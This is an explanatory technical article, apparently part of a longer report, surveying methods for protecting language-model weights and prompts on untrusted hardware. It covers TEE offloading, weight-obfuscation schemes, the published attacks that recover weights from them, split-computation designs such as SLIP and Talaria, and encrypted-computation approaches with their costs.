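A TEE in the main processor could run the whole model, but main processors multiply large tables slowly. *SpliTEE* (2026) found a GPU 10 to 27 times as fast as an Intel TDX TEE for answers of up to 800 tokens, and *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) put the slowdown at roughly 50 times. Recent NVIDIA server chips avoid the problem with their confidential mode, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that mature support hardly extends beyond those chips. Older servers, desktop computers and small devices therefore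 generally need another method.

On such machines, the GPU usually does the heavy multiplication XW in each layer, and the TEE does the light steps in between. This split goes back to Slalom, a 2019 design that hides the input text from the GPU but not the weights. The TEE adds random numbers R to the input X, the GPU returns (X + R)W, and the TEE subtracts RW, which it has calculated in advance.

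To hide the weights instead, the steps are:

1. The TEE gives the GPU disguised weights, written O(W).
2. The GPU receives the input X and returns X·O(W).
3. The TEE undoes the effect of the disguise and obtains XW.

The customer can see X, but the text belongs to the customer anyway.

The safest disguise would add a random number to every weight, so that the GPU receives W + R and the thief sees only noise. The GPU would return XW + XR, and the TEE would have to subtract XR. But R is as large as W, so calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, and using the GPU saves the TEE no work. Slalom's trick of calculating the correction in advance doesn't help, because XR depends on text that the customer hasn't typed yet.

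### Four cheap disguises

Practical schemes therefore use disguises with a regular pattern that makes them quick to undo. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* sorts the common ones into four kinds. The table below shows how much computation it takes to undo each kind for one token when W is 4,096 × 4,096. At that size, computing XW takes 16.8 million multiplications.

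| Disguise | The GPU receives | The TEE then | Calculations in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuting (shuffling) the columns | WΠ | puts the results back in order | None, only copying |
| Scaling each column by a secret factor | WD | divides each result by its factor | 4,096 |
| Sparse mask, which alters a few weights | W + S | subtracts XS | About 168,000 if S alters 1% of the weights |
| Low-rank mask, which alters every weight | W + AB | subtracts (XA)B | About 16,000 if A has 2 columns |
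| Fully random mask | W + R | subtracts XR | 16.8 million |

The low-rank mask is the product of a tall, narrow matrix A and a short, wide matrix B, as in LoRA fine-tuning. The TEE never has to calculate the full-size product. It multiplies X by A, which gives very few numbers, and then multiplies those by B.

A 2-by-2 example shows scaling and permutation at work. Let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let X be (2, 1). The correct answer is

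XW = (2×1 + 1×3, 2×2 + 1×4) = (5, 8)

The TEE doubles the first column, triples the second and swaps them. The GPU receives a table with the rows (6, 2) and (12, 6), and returns

(2×6 + 1×12, 2×2 + 1×6) = (24, 10)

The TEE swaps the two numbers back to get (10, 24), then divides the first by 2 and the second by 3 to get (5, 8). The GPU has done all the multiplying without holding W.

### Shuffled weights and the ArrowMatch attack

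Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) warned in *No Privacy Left Outside* that the owner of a device can effectively steal a model stored on it, even when a TEE shields part of the model. TransLinkGuard, one response, shuffles the weights of every layer in a secret order, and the TEE rearranges the numbers passing between layers to match. Without the order, the weights produce nonsense. A thief guessing the order for one layer with 4,096 positions would have one chance in 4,096 factorial, a number with about 13,000 digits.

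Li and colleagues assumed that the thief could read everything on the GPU and had less than 1% of the training data. They tested five models, the largest being ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-7B. The thief loaded the shuffled weights into a model of the same design and trained it. The stolen copy of Llama2-7B scored 0.47% on school mathematics problems, compared with 42.68% for the original. Averaged over all the tests, the stolen copies did 1.01 times as well as copies made without any weights.

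These results were accurate for that thief, but a real thief doesn't have to start by training from meaningless weights. Most of these schemes protect a fine-tuned version of a public model, so the thief can look for the public weights inside the disguised ones.

*Game of Arrows* (USENIX Security 2025) turned this into an attack called ArrowMatch, which treats each column of weights as an arrow with a length and a direction. Scaling a column changes its length and permuting the columns changes their order, but neither changes a column's direction. In the example above, the GPU received the columns (6, 12) and (2, 6). Suppose the public model has the columns (1, 2.9) and (2.1, 4). The second number in (2, 6) is three times the first, which is close to the ratio in (1, 2.9). The second number in (6, 12) is twice the first, which is close to the ratio in (2.1, 4). These matches reveal the secret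 order to the thief. Comparing the lengths of the matched columns then gives a rough value for each scaling factor, and a little training on the protected model's answers corrects the remaining errors.

If each column had only two numbers, unrelated arrows would often point in similar directions by chance. With hundreds or thousands of numbers, two unrelated arrows are almost always close to a right angle, so the true partner stands out clearly. The thief therefore doesn't have to guess the order, and the odds of 1 in 4,096 factorial are irrelevant. According to Liu and colleagues, five widely used schemes left directions intact.

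### ArrowCloak

The *Game of Arrows* researchers proposed ArrowCloak to hide the directions. The TEE mixes some of the secret columns into one new column v. It then replaces each column w of the model with

p·w + q·v

where p and q are secret numbers that differ from column to column, and shuffles the results. Adding a different amount of v turns each arrow by a different angle.

In the 2-by-2 example, let v be the sum of the two columns, (3, 7). The TEE adds v once to the doubled first column and twice to the tripled second column, giving (5, 13) and (12, 26), then swaps the two. The GPU returns (50, 23). The TEE swaps these numbers back, calculates Xv = 2×3 + 1×7 = 13, subtracts 13 from the first and 26 from the second, and divides by 2 and 3 to get (5, 8). The TEE multiplies with the secret column only once, to calculate Xv. For BERT-base, a small language model, the corrections took about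 0.2% of the arithmetic needed to run all the protected multiplications in the TEE.

This worked well against ArrowMatch. The disguised arrows looked almost as unrelated to the public ones as random arrows would, and the attack did little better than one without access to the weights.

The *Game of Arrows* researchers also argued that no attack could work efficiently, because recovering the weights amounted to solving a problem called learning with errors (LWE). In LWE, someone has to find a secret from many equations of the form

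b = A·s + e

where small random errors e spoil every equation and the numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed maximum. Cryptographers believe this is hard and base a good deal of modern encryption on it. ArrowCloak's equation looks similar. The public weights equal the disguised weights multiplied by a secret table, plus the small changes made in fine-tuning, which take the place of e.

Liu and colleagues found that the argument fails in several ways. Most basically, it runs in the wrong direction. A proof that ArrowCloak is hard to break must show that any method for breaking it would also solve LWE. *Game of Arrows* showed only that ArrowCloak's equation can be written in the form of an LWE problem, which is also true of many easy problems. The conversion to whole numbers is also wrong, because it multiplies one side of the equation by a scaling factor twice and the other side once.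 Finally, LWE requires A and e to be independent, but here both come from the same fine-tuned weights.

A scheme whose security proof fails may still be secure, but nobody has shown that it is. After ArrowCloak's proof failed, the evidence for its security was how well it had resisted known attacks.

### TSQP and LoRO

Two other designs appeared in the same year. TSQP protects quantised models by scaling and by training the model to look less like the public version. *LoRO* uses the low-rank mask and alters every weight, because Xiong, Sun and colleagues had separately found a statistical weakness in the earlier schemes and an attack that used prior knowledge of the model.

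In the published results for *LoRO*, the thief's accuracy was 0.94 times the baseline, which is apparently the accuracy of a thief who sees no weights, compared with at least 3.37 times for earlier methods. Answers took 1.49 times as long as without protection, compared with 112 times for a model run entirely in a TEE. As with TransLinkGuard, the security result depended on which attacks LoRO's designers had thought of.

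### Noise that repeats

An attack that needs no public model appeared in February 2026. TransLinkGuard's TEE has to rearrange numbers between layers, and the thief, who sees them before and after, could work out the order by comparing them. To prevent this, the TEE adds random noise m before rearranging. The GPU multiplies the noisy numbers by W, and the TEE subtracts the noise's effect, mW. This kind of mask is perfectly secure if the TEE uses each m only once.

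Calculating mW for fresh noise requires the same slow multiplication that offloading was meant to spare the TEE. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured more than 70 milliseconds per layer for LLaMA-3 8B, or over 2 seconds per token. With a 128-token prompt, the first word of the answer took 187 seconds. Fast systems therefore prepare a small set of noise vectors, typically about ten, and their products with W at start-up, then mix them in random proportions to make each new m. This reduces the wait for the first word to 3.61 seconds.

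The noise is always a mixture of the same ten vectors, and only their proportions change. It therefore covers only a tiny part of a space with 14,336 dimensions. After collecting slightly more than ten samples, an attacker can identify that part, filter it out of everything the TEE sends, and read off the secret order. The scheme repeats an old mistake in cryptography by reusing a key that is safe to use only once.

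| Model | Time to recover one layer's order |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 25.4 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100.7 minutes |

At that rate, the 32 layers of the 8B model would take a little over three hours on a single processor thread. The result is an exact copy, and the reconstructed 8B model scored 82.34% on the mathematics test, the same as the original.

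Saini and colleagues tried two obvious repairs, but neither stopped the attack. Preparing more noise vectors made the attack take proportionally longer, and mixing a random selection of them each time meant the thief needed more samples.

They ran the attack on a simulation of TransLinkGuard's protocol, and TransLinkGuard's paper doesn't specify exactly how the system prepares mW. A vendor could compute a huge supply of noise on its own computers and have the TEE use each piece once. But for the 8B model, the noise and its effects take about 74 KB per layer for each token, or 2.4 MB per token across all layers. A million tokens would use 2.4 TB, so this could suit a device that answers a few questions a day but not a bank's server.

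Their measurements also cast doubt on the speed of these systems. TransLinkGuard's TEE does only about 0.01% of the arithmetic for Llama2-7B, but with prepared noise, the protected 8B model produced 18 tokens per second, against 240 without protection. The arithmetic share doesn't include the time spent passing numbers between the TEE and the GPU at every layer.

The same flaw affects the integrity checks in TSQP and in an earlier scheme, Soter. To catch tampering, these checks mix test inputs with known answers into the GPU's work, but they build the tests from ten stored examples. A thief can recognise the tests, process them correctly and falsify everything else. For on-premises use this matters less than losing the weights, because a customer has little reason to sabotage its own answers.

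### One mask direction shared by every column

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues' ArrowRevelio attack defeated ArrowCloak. It exploits the fact that every column contains some amount of the same v. An attacker cannot separate v from the rest of a single column, but can identify it across a table of 768 columns with a standard statistical method for finding the strongest common direction. The attacker then removes that direction from both the disguised and the public weights. This leaves the other 767 dimensions untouched, and the earlier method of matching arrows works again in those.

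The mask was easy to find because it was strong. In the three models where Liu and colleagues measured the error, the estimate of the mask's direction was within 0.032 degrees of the true one. A weaker mask would be harder to find, but it would also turn the arrows less.

ArrowRevelio assumes that the thief has the public original and the disguised weights. It needs no questions to the model and no training data, and for BERT-base it took under 12 seconds. The researchers tried it on six fine-tuned models, using ArrowCloak's released code to choose the secret numbers:

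| Model and task | Original | Reconstruction | Same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, sorting images into 100 classes | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, judging whether a review is positive | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, same task | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The attack put at least 99.92% of the columns in the right place in all six. The other two were image generators, whose reconstructions produced recognisably similar pictures with different details. BERT's fine-tuning changes met both statistical conditions required by ArrowCloak's LWE argument in every layer, but the attack still recovered the model almost perfectly.

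The natural repair is to use many mask directions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT and compared the TEE's correction work with the work of doing all the protected multiplications inside the TEE:

| Mask directions | Columns matched | Same answer as the original | Work in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
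| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The task has two possible answers, so agreement near 50% means the stolen model does no better than random guessing. ArrowCloak becomes safe against this attack at about the point where the GPU no longer saves any work. A larger model would probably have the same problem, because the fraction of each column that the mask hides and the fraction of the work left to the TEE both depend on the ratio of mask directions to table size.

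### Collapse, an attack on the whole family

In September 2026, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* treated all these schemes as one. However a designer combines permutation, scaling, sparse masks and low-rank masks, the result can always be rewritten as

(W + S + AB)·D·Π

So an attack on this formula works on every scheme made from the four disguises. The researchers, from Tsinghua University, called their attack Collapse. Permutation and scaling preserve the directions of the weight vectors, a sparse mask changes too few weights to alter a vector's direction much, and a low-rank mask disturbs only a few dimensions.

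Collapse removes the low-rank mask by comparing several disguised versions of the same weights. Many schemes produce these versions because the TEE keeps changing its secret numbers so that a thief can't study one disguise for long. Each version hides a different part of the same W, and four are enough for the thief to separate the mask from the weights. Changing the secret numbers more often can therefore make the theft easier.

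The thief in these tests had the disguised versions, the public original and a few labelled examples. The tests covered ten combinations of model and task, using BERT, ViT and two Qwen2.5 models, the larger with 1.5 billion weights.

| What the thief had to work with | Average accuracy of the surrogate |
|---|---|
| Unprotected weights | 91.1% |
| NNSplitter (sparse mask) | 90.5% |
| TSQP (scaling) | 90.5% |
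| TransLinkGuard (permutation) | 90.6% |
| LoRO (low-rank mask) | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak (three disguises combined) | 90.3% |
| All four disguises combined | 90.0% |
| The public model and the labelled examples only | 62.5% |

Against this attack, the disguises lowered the thief's accuracy by about one percentage point. Many of the schemes had passed tests in which the thief used the disguised weights as they were, without Collapse. Such a thief got only about 40%, worse than ignoring the disguised weights and starting from the public model.

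The tests covered only how each scheme treats the weights, not the complete system. This could matter for TSQP, whose special training is part of its protection. Each accuracy figure comes from a single run, though the gap between 90% and 62.5% is too large to be due to chance. The models were small, but several of the defences were also supported by tests on small models.

### The extended defence

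The same researchers then proposed two new disguises. One mixes columns in pairs, so that each column on the GPU is a combination of two real ones and no single arrow survives. The other does the same to the rows, which requires the TEE to scramble the input X to match. With M and N as the secret mixing tables, the GPU receives

XM and M⁻¹(W + S + AB)N

M⁻¹ cancels M, so the GPU's result equals X(W + S + AB)N. The TEE then removes N and the masks. Because each mixing table has only a couple of non-zero numbers per column, this takes little more arithmetic than scaling.

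Collapse then produced surrogates with an average accuracy of 62.2%, practically the same as with the public model alone. But the thief still gained something on one task, where the copy of the smallest Qwen model scored 66.9%, compared with 51.2% without the weights.

The researchers ran the existing Collapse attack with the same settings. They leave adapting it to the new disguises for future work and claim no general guarantee. TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak also withstood the attacks in their designers' own tests, so a vendor should wait for other groups to attack the new scheme before trusting it with weights.

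The prototype is also slow. One block of BERT took 903 milliseconds to process 768 tokens. The GPU's calculations took about 5 milliseconds of that, and the rest went on disguising, copying and correcting. BERT has 12 such blocks, so one pass through this model of 110 million weights would take nearly 11 seconds. ArrowCloak was just as slow on the same prototype. The prototype ran on Python and ordinary network-style connections, so better engineering would make it much faster, but it would need an enormous speedup to compete with a confidential GPU.

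Wang, Guan and colleagues similarly argue in *SLIM* that schemes with security guarantees spend too much time communicating with the TEE, while the efficient ones are insecure. They propose a framework to avoid this tradeoff.

### Models trained from scratch

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and the last stage of Collapse all need the public model that the protected model was fine-tuned from. Liu and colleagues tried to match a disguised, fine-tuned GPT-2 against a different GPT-2 with the same architecture, trained separately. They matched only 0.09% of the columns correctly, and the reconstructed model scored 51.83% on a two-choice test. If a vendor trains its own model and never publishes any version of it, these attacks have nothing to match against.

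Such a model is still exposed to the February attack if the TEE reuses its noise, because that attack uses only the numbers passing between the TEE and the GPU. The early stages of Collapse don't need a public model either. They compare the disguised versions with one another and remove the low-rank mask. A thief would then have nearly genuine weights, with the columns in the wrong order and at the wrong scale. It is unknown whether a thief could recover the rest without a public model, since all the models in the Collapse tests came from public ones.

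A vendor may also supply the missing reference by accident if an earlier version of its model leaks, as Mistral's did. Every later version fine-tuned from the leaked one then becomes easier to recover. Hiding which public model the vendor started from won't help, because the thief can try each candidate and see which one fits. In the GPT-2 test, the right candidate scored 0.805 on a simple measure of fit and the wrong one 0.009.

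More fine-tuning might offer some protection. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 for only three passes through the data, and the matching relies on the changes being small. Much longer training on private records would move the columns further from the public ones, but these experiments don't show how far would be enough. The vendor most at risk is therefore probably a small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on medical records and sells it to hospitals with older GPUs. Such a company is also the most likely to want a cheap disguise.

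## Splitting the computation between vendor and customer: SLIP and Talaria

The disguises in ArrowCloak and similar schemes failed because the customer's GPU held every weight in some form, and a thief could study them for as long as they liked. Other designs never place a complete copy of the weights on the customer's machine. Another machine, which the vendor trusts, must then help compute every answer, and its location matters a great deal.

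### How SLIP divides the weights

In *SLIP* (2024), Refael, Hakim and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, proposed splitting a model between a cheap device that a thief might control and a secure machine, such as the vendor's cloud server. The device does nearly all the arithmetic, while the secure machine stores the small part of the weights that matters most.

SLIP finds that part with singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a table as a sum of simpler tables, ordered from strongest to weakest. For example, the table with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a stronger table with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and a weaker one with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The secure machine keeps the stronger table and gives the device the weaker one.

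A real table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights can have 4,096 such components, and SLIP holds back only the strongest few. Each is a column multiplied by a row, so ten of them need

10 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 81,920 multiplications

per token, or 0.5% of the 16.8 million for the whole table. Holding back just one is unsafe, because a thief can calculate it from a small number of queries.

The two machines have to exchange intermediate results at each split layer. If they did so openly, the device would know the layer's true input and output, and enough such pairs would let a thief solve for the missing weights. The secure machine therefore masks what it sends. With W_D for the device's part of the table, the steps are:

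1. Before any prompt arrives, the secure machine picks random numbers R and calculates RW_D.
2. When the layer's input X is ready, it sends the device X + R.
3. The device returns (X + R)W_D.
4. The secure machine subtracts RW_D, which leaves XW_D, and adds the result from its own part of the table.

In the small example, let X be (2, 1) and R be (10, 20). The device receives (12, 21) and returns (−9, 9). Subtracting the prepared correction, (−10, 10), leaves (1, −1). Adding the secure machine's own part, (6, 6), gives the correct answer, (7, 5).

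The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around after a large maximum, so X + R is equally likely to be any value and reveals nothing about X. This works only if the secure machine uses each R once. Fast versions of TransLinkGuard were insecure because they reused a small stock of noise.

Preparing a fresh RW_D for every token takes about 200 times as much work as the secure machine does on that table while generating the answer. The vendor can do this overnight on idle GPUs, but it doesn't reduce the total computation for the split layers.

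The masks also fail to hide the input-output pairs of a split layer that sits between two unsplit ones. The device runs the unsplit layers by itself, so it computes the split layer's true input and needs its true output to continue. Splitting consecutive layers hides the values between them. A cautious vendor would split every layer and accept the extra preparation and traffic.

### What the SLIP experiments found

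Refael and colleagues removed components from Llama2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small and measured perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In each model, removing fewer than ten components from certain tables in a single block raised perplexity from around 10 to the thousands. Skipping whole blocks did the most damage when the blocks were near the bottom of the model, as in the SOLID experiments.

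Breaking a model is easy, so the vendor also needs to know whether a thief can repair it. The researchers fine-tuned the exposed part of Phi-2 for ten passes over Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The versions that left between 92% and 97.5% of the model on the device resisted recovery. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one small model, one public dataset and a light form of fine-tuning (LoRA).

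The tests also did not include thieves who have the model's public original, which thieves used to defeat many of the disguises. Such a thief could calculate the original's strongest components, add them to the exposed part, and perhaps get a working copy without any training.

The speed figures come from a simulation of a simplified Llama 2 that had only feed-forward layers, a third of which were split. The device's calculations took 150 milliseconds, data transfer took 71, and the cloud server's calculations took less than 1.

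*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same group, proves that the device learns nothing from the masked exchange that it couldn't learn by querying the model normally. The proof covers a feed-forward network with every layer split, and it holds regardless of the thief's computing power. But it assumes that the split is "safe", meaning that the exposed weights help a thief no more than ordinary queries would. Whether the split is safe is the main question for a vendor, and the evidence that it is still comes from the test on Phi-2.

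*SLIP-SEC* also adds a check against a device that returns false results in order to probe the secret part. The secure machine keeps a few secret random rows Z and calculates W_D·Z in advance (with Z turned on its side so that the sizes fit). It can then test each reply with a few short multiplications. With a maximum near 2 billion, two such rows and 32 layers, the chance of accepting a false result is

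32 ÷ (2,000,000,000)² ≈ 1 in 10¹⁷

Nobody seems to have published an attack on SLIP by early December 2026, though it is unclear how many people have tried.

A more basic objection for a bank is that both machines receive the prompt in readable form. Refael and colleagues leave prompt privacy to future work. If the secure machine is the vendor's server, the vendor can read everything the bank asks. A TEE in the bank's building would keep the text on site, but the bank could then attack the TEE, and someone would have to keep supplying it with masks.

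### Talaria: weights in the cloud, prompts in a sealed machine

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* presents Talaria, a March 2026 design from Peking University and the Chinese technology company Tencent that reverses SLIP's arrangement. The weights stay in the vendor's cloud on ordinary GPUs, which do the multiplications by weights. A confidential virtual machine keeps the customer's prompt and answer and does all the computation that needs no weights, such as normalising the numbers and choosing the next token.

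In Talaria, the virtual machine masks each layer's input E by adding random numbers M, and the GPU returns EW + MW, where W is the layer's weights. The virtual machine would normally need W to compute MW and subtract it. Talaria avoids this with a setup step in which the virtual machine sends the GPU a table B of m random rows and the GPU returns BW. For each token, the virtual machine generates M by mixing the rows of B in secret random proportions P, so that M = PB. It can then remove the mask by subtracting P(BW), which equals MW.

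The researchers tested three published attacks that try to reconstruct text from intermediate results. They used four datasets, including patients' notes, and gave the attacker 80% of each for training. The strongest attack recovered an average of 97.56% of prompt tokens and 97.51% of answer tokens from unprotected inference, compared with 1.34% and 1.25% from Talaria. Talaria's answers were identical to the unprotected model's.

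These figures are probably too optimistic, because the vendor knows B. The researchers warn in an appendix that the cloud could filter out masks confined to a few known directions, and masks made as PB are confined in this way. Suppose B is the single row (1, 1, 0) and the true values are (5, 2, 7). If P is 40, the GPU receives (45, 42, 7). The 7 is unmasked, and subtracting 42 from 45 gives the difference between the other two values. None of the three attacks, as the researchers describe them, begins with this kind of filtering.

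Adding rows to B hides more of the prompt but increases the virtual machine's computation. Once B has as many rows as W, removing the mask takes as much multiplication as running the layer inside the virtual machine, and BW contains enough information to calculate W.

The researchers compared Talaria with two other designs based on confidential virtual machines, using 100-token answers and up to 32 customers at once. Talaria had the lowest delays, and its lead grew with the number of customers. However, one of the other designs was a weak baseline because it loaded a separate copy of the model for each customer, whereas a vendor with confidential GPUs could serve many customers from one sealed copy.

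The virtual machine also has to stay in the vendor's cloud. It handles each layer's true input and output, so a customer who could read its memory would have enough equations to solve for a table with 4,096 rows after about 4,096 tokens, or eight prompts of 512. Moving it to the customer's building would expose it to the interposer attacks. The distance would also make it slow, since each layer needs about four exchanges, one after another. For a model with 32 layers and a 10-millisecond round trip, that is

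32 × 4 × 10 milliseconds = 1.28 seconds per token

### Computing on encrypted data

Multi-party computation is one of two branches of cryptography that can protect prompts and weights without trusted hardware. Several computers each hold a random-looking share of every secret number. For example, if numbers wrap around to 0 after 99, the number 5 can be split into 92 and 13, which add up to 105 and wrap around to 5. Either share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The computers can add secrets by adding their own shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply or compare secrets. The secrets are safe as long as the computers' owners do not pool their shares.

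*PUMA* (2023) applied this to LLaMA-7B, keeping both the weights and the prompt secret, and took about five minutes per token. It used three parties and assumed that all of them followed the protocol. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, this was the first test on a model of that size.

The traffic is also heavy. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts it at about 285 GB for an early system, Iron, and 60 GB for a later one, BOLT. Even 60 GB would take eight minutes to send over a 1-gigabit line.

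More recent systems use GPUs and prepare much of the random material in advance. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) makes one such two-server method 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast on BERT and GPT-style models. Its default setting treats the weights as public, so a vendor of a closed-weight model would have to secret-share the weights too, which adds overhead.

Homomorphic encryption lets a single server calculate with encrypted numbers. Suppose the server holds the weights 3 and 2, and a customer wants to know 3a + 2b for a = 4 and b = 5 without revealing either input. The customer multiplies both inputs by a secret 7 and sends 28 and 35. The server calculates 3 × 28 + 2 × 35 = 154 without sending out its weights, and the customer divides the result by 7 to get 22.

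Real schemes are much harder to break than this, partly because they add small random errors. The errors grow with each calculation, so the server has to refresh the encrypted numbers regularly, a slow step called bootstrapping. The server also has to approximate operations such as division with long chains of additions and multiplications. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSETTA* that such operations took more than 70% of the time that *Cachemir*, an earlier system, needed to generate a token.

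| System | Method | Work done | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Three parties | One LLaMA-7B token | About 5 minutes |
| BumbleBee | Two parties, CPUs | One LLaMA-7B token | About 8 minutes |
| Cachemir | Homomorphic, GPU | One Llama-3-8B token | Under 100 seconds |
| TurboFHE | Homomorphic, one GPU | Reading a 128-token prompt, Llama-3-8B | 85.3 seconds |
| TurboFHE | Homomorphic, eight GPUs | The same | 21.6 seconds |

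*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports the figure of under 100 seconds. ROSETTA generated tokens 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as Cachemir on the same hardware, which would bring that figure down to roughly 50 to 70 seconds. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the prompt-reading times and mentions a rival that took 20 seconds on eight GPUs. These times don't include generating the answer, which is slow.

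At 100 seconds per token, a 200-token answer takes about five and a half hours. An unprotected model of the same size produced 240 tokens per second in the TransLinkGuard experiments, which is about 24,000 times as fast. Speeds have improved since PUMA, but they remain far below those of a confidential GPU, which runs only a few per cent slower than an ordinary one.

Most of these systems also need the customer's computer to decrypt each token and send it back encrypted before the server can generate the next one. *AR-HE*, the system in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), runs the whole loop on the server. It took 544 seconds per token for GPT-2 small, and the projected time for Llama-3-8B is 26 minutes per token, counting only the bootstrapping.

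### What each design would mean for a customer

| Design | What leaves the customer's building | Works without a network link | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIP with the vendor's server | Readable prompts and masked results | No | Every prompt, to the vendor |
| SLIP with a TEE on site | Nothing, once the masks have arrived | Yes, until the masks run out | The secret components, if the customer breaks the TEE |
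| Talaria | Encrypted prompts | No | Part of the masked values, to the vendor |
| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted prompts | No | The answers, which the customer can use for distillation |
| Multi-party computation | Random shares, in large volumes | No | Everything, if the parties pool their shares |

Distillation remains possible under every design in the table, as it does with a sealed model. The homomorphic design would still need a network link even if the customer held the encrypted weights, because the output would be encrypted with the vendor's key and only the vendor could decrypt it.

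A customer whose rules forbid any transfer would have to ask its regulator whether encrypted text counts. On an isolated network, only SLIP with a TEE is possible. It would face the same hardware attacks as a fully sealed model and would also require managing a supply of masks.

Because the vendor has to take part in every answer, it can count a customer's tokens exactly, limit them, and stop the service at once if the customer breaks the contract.
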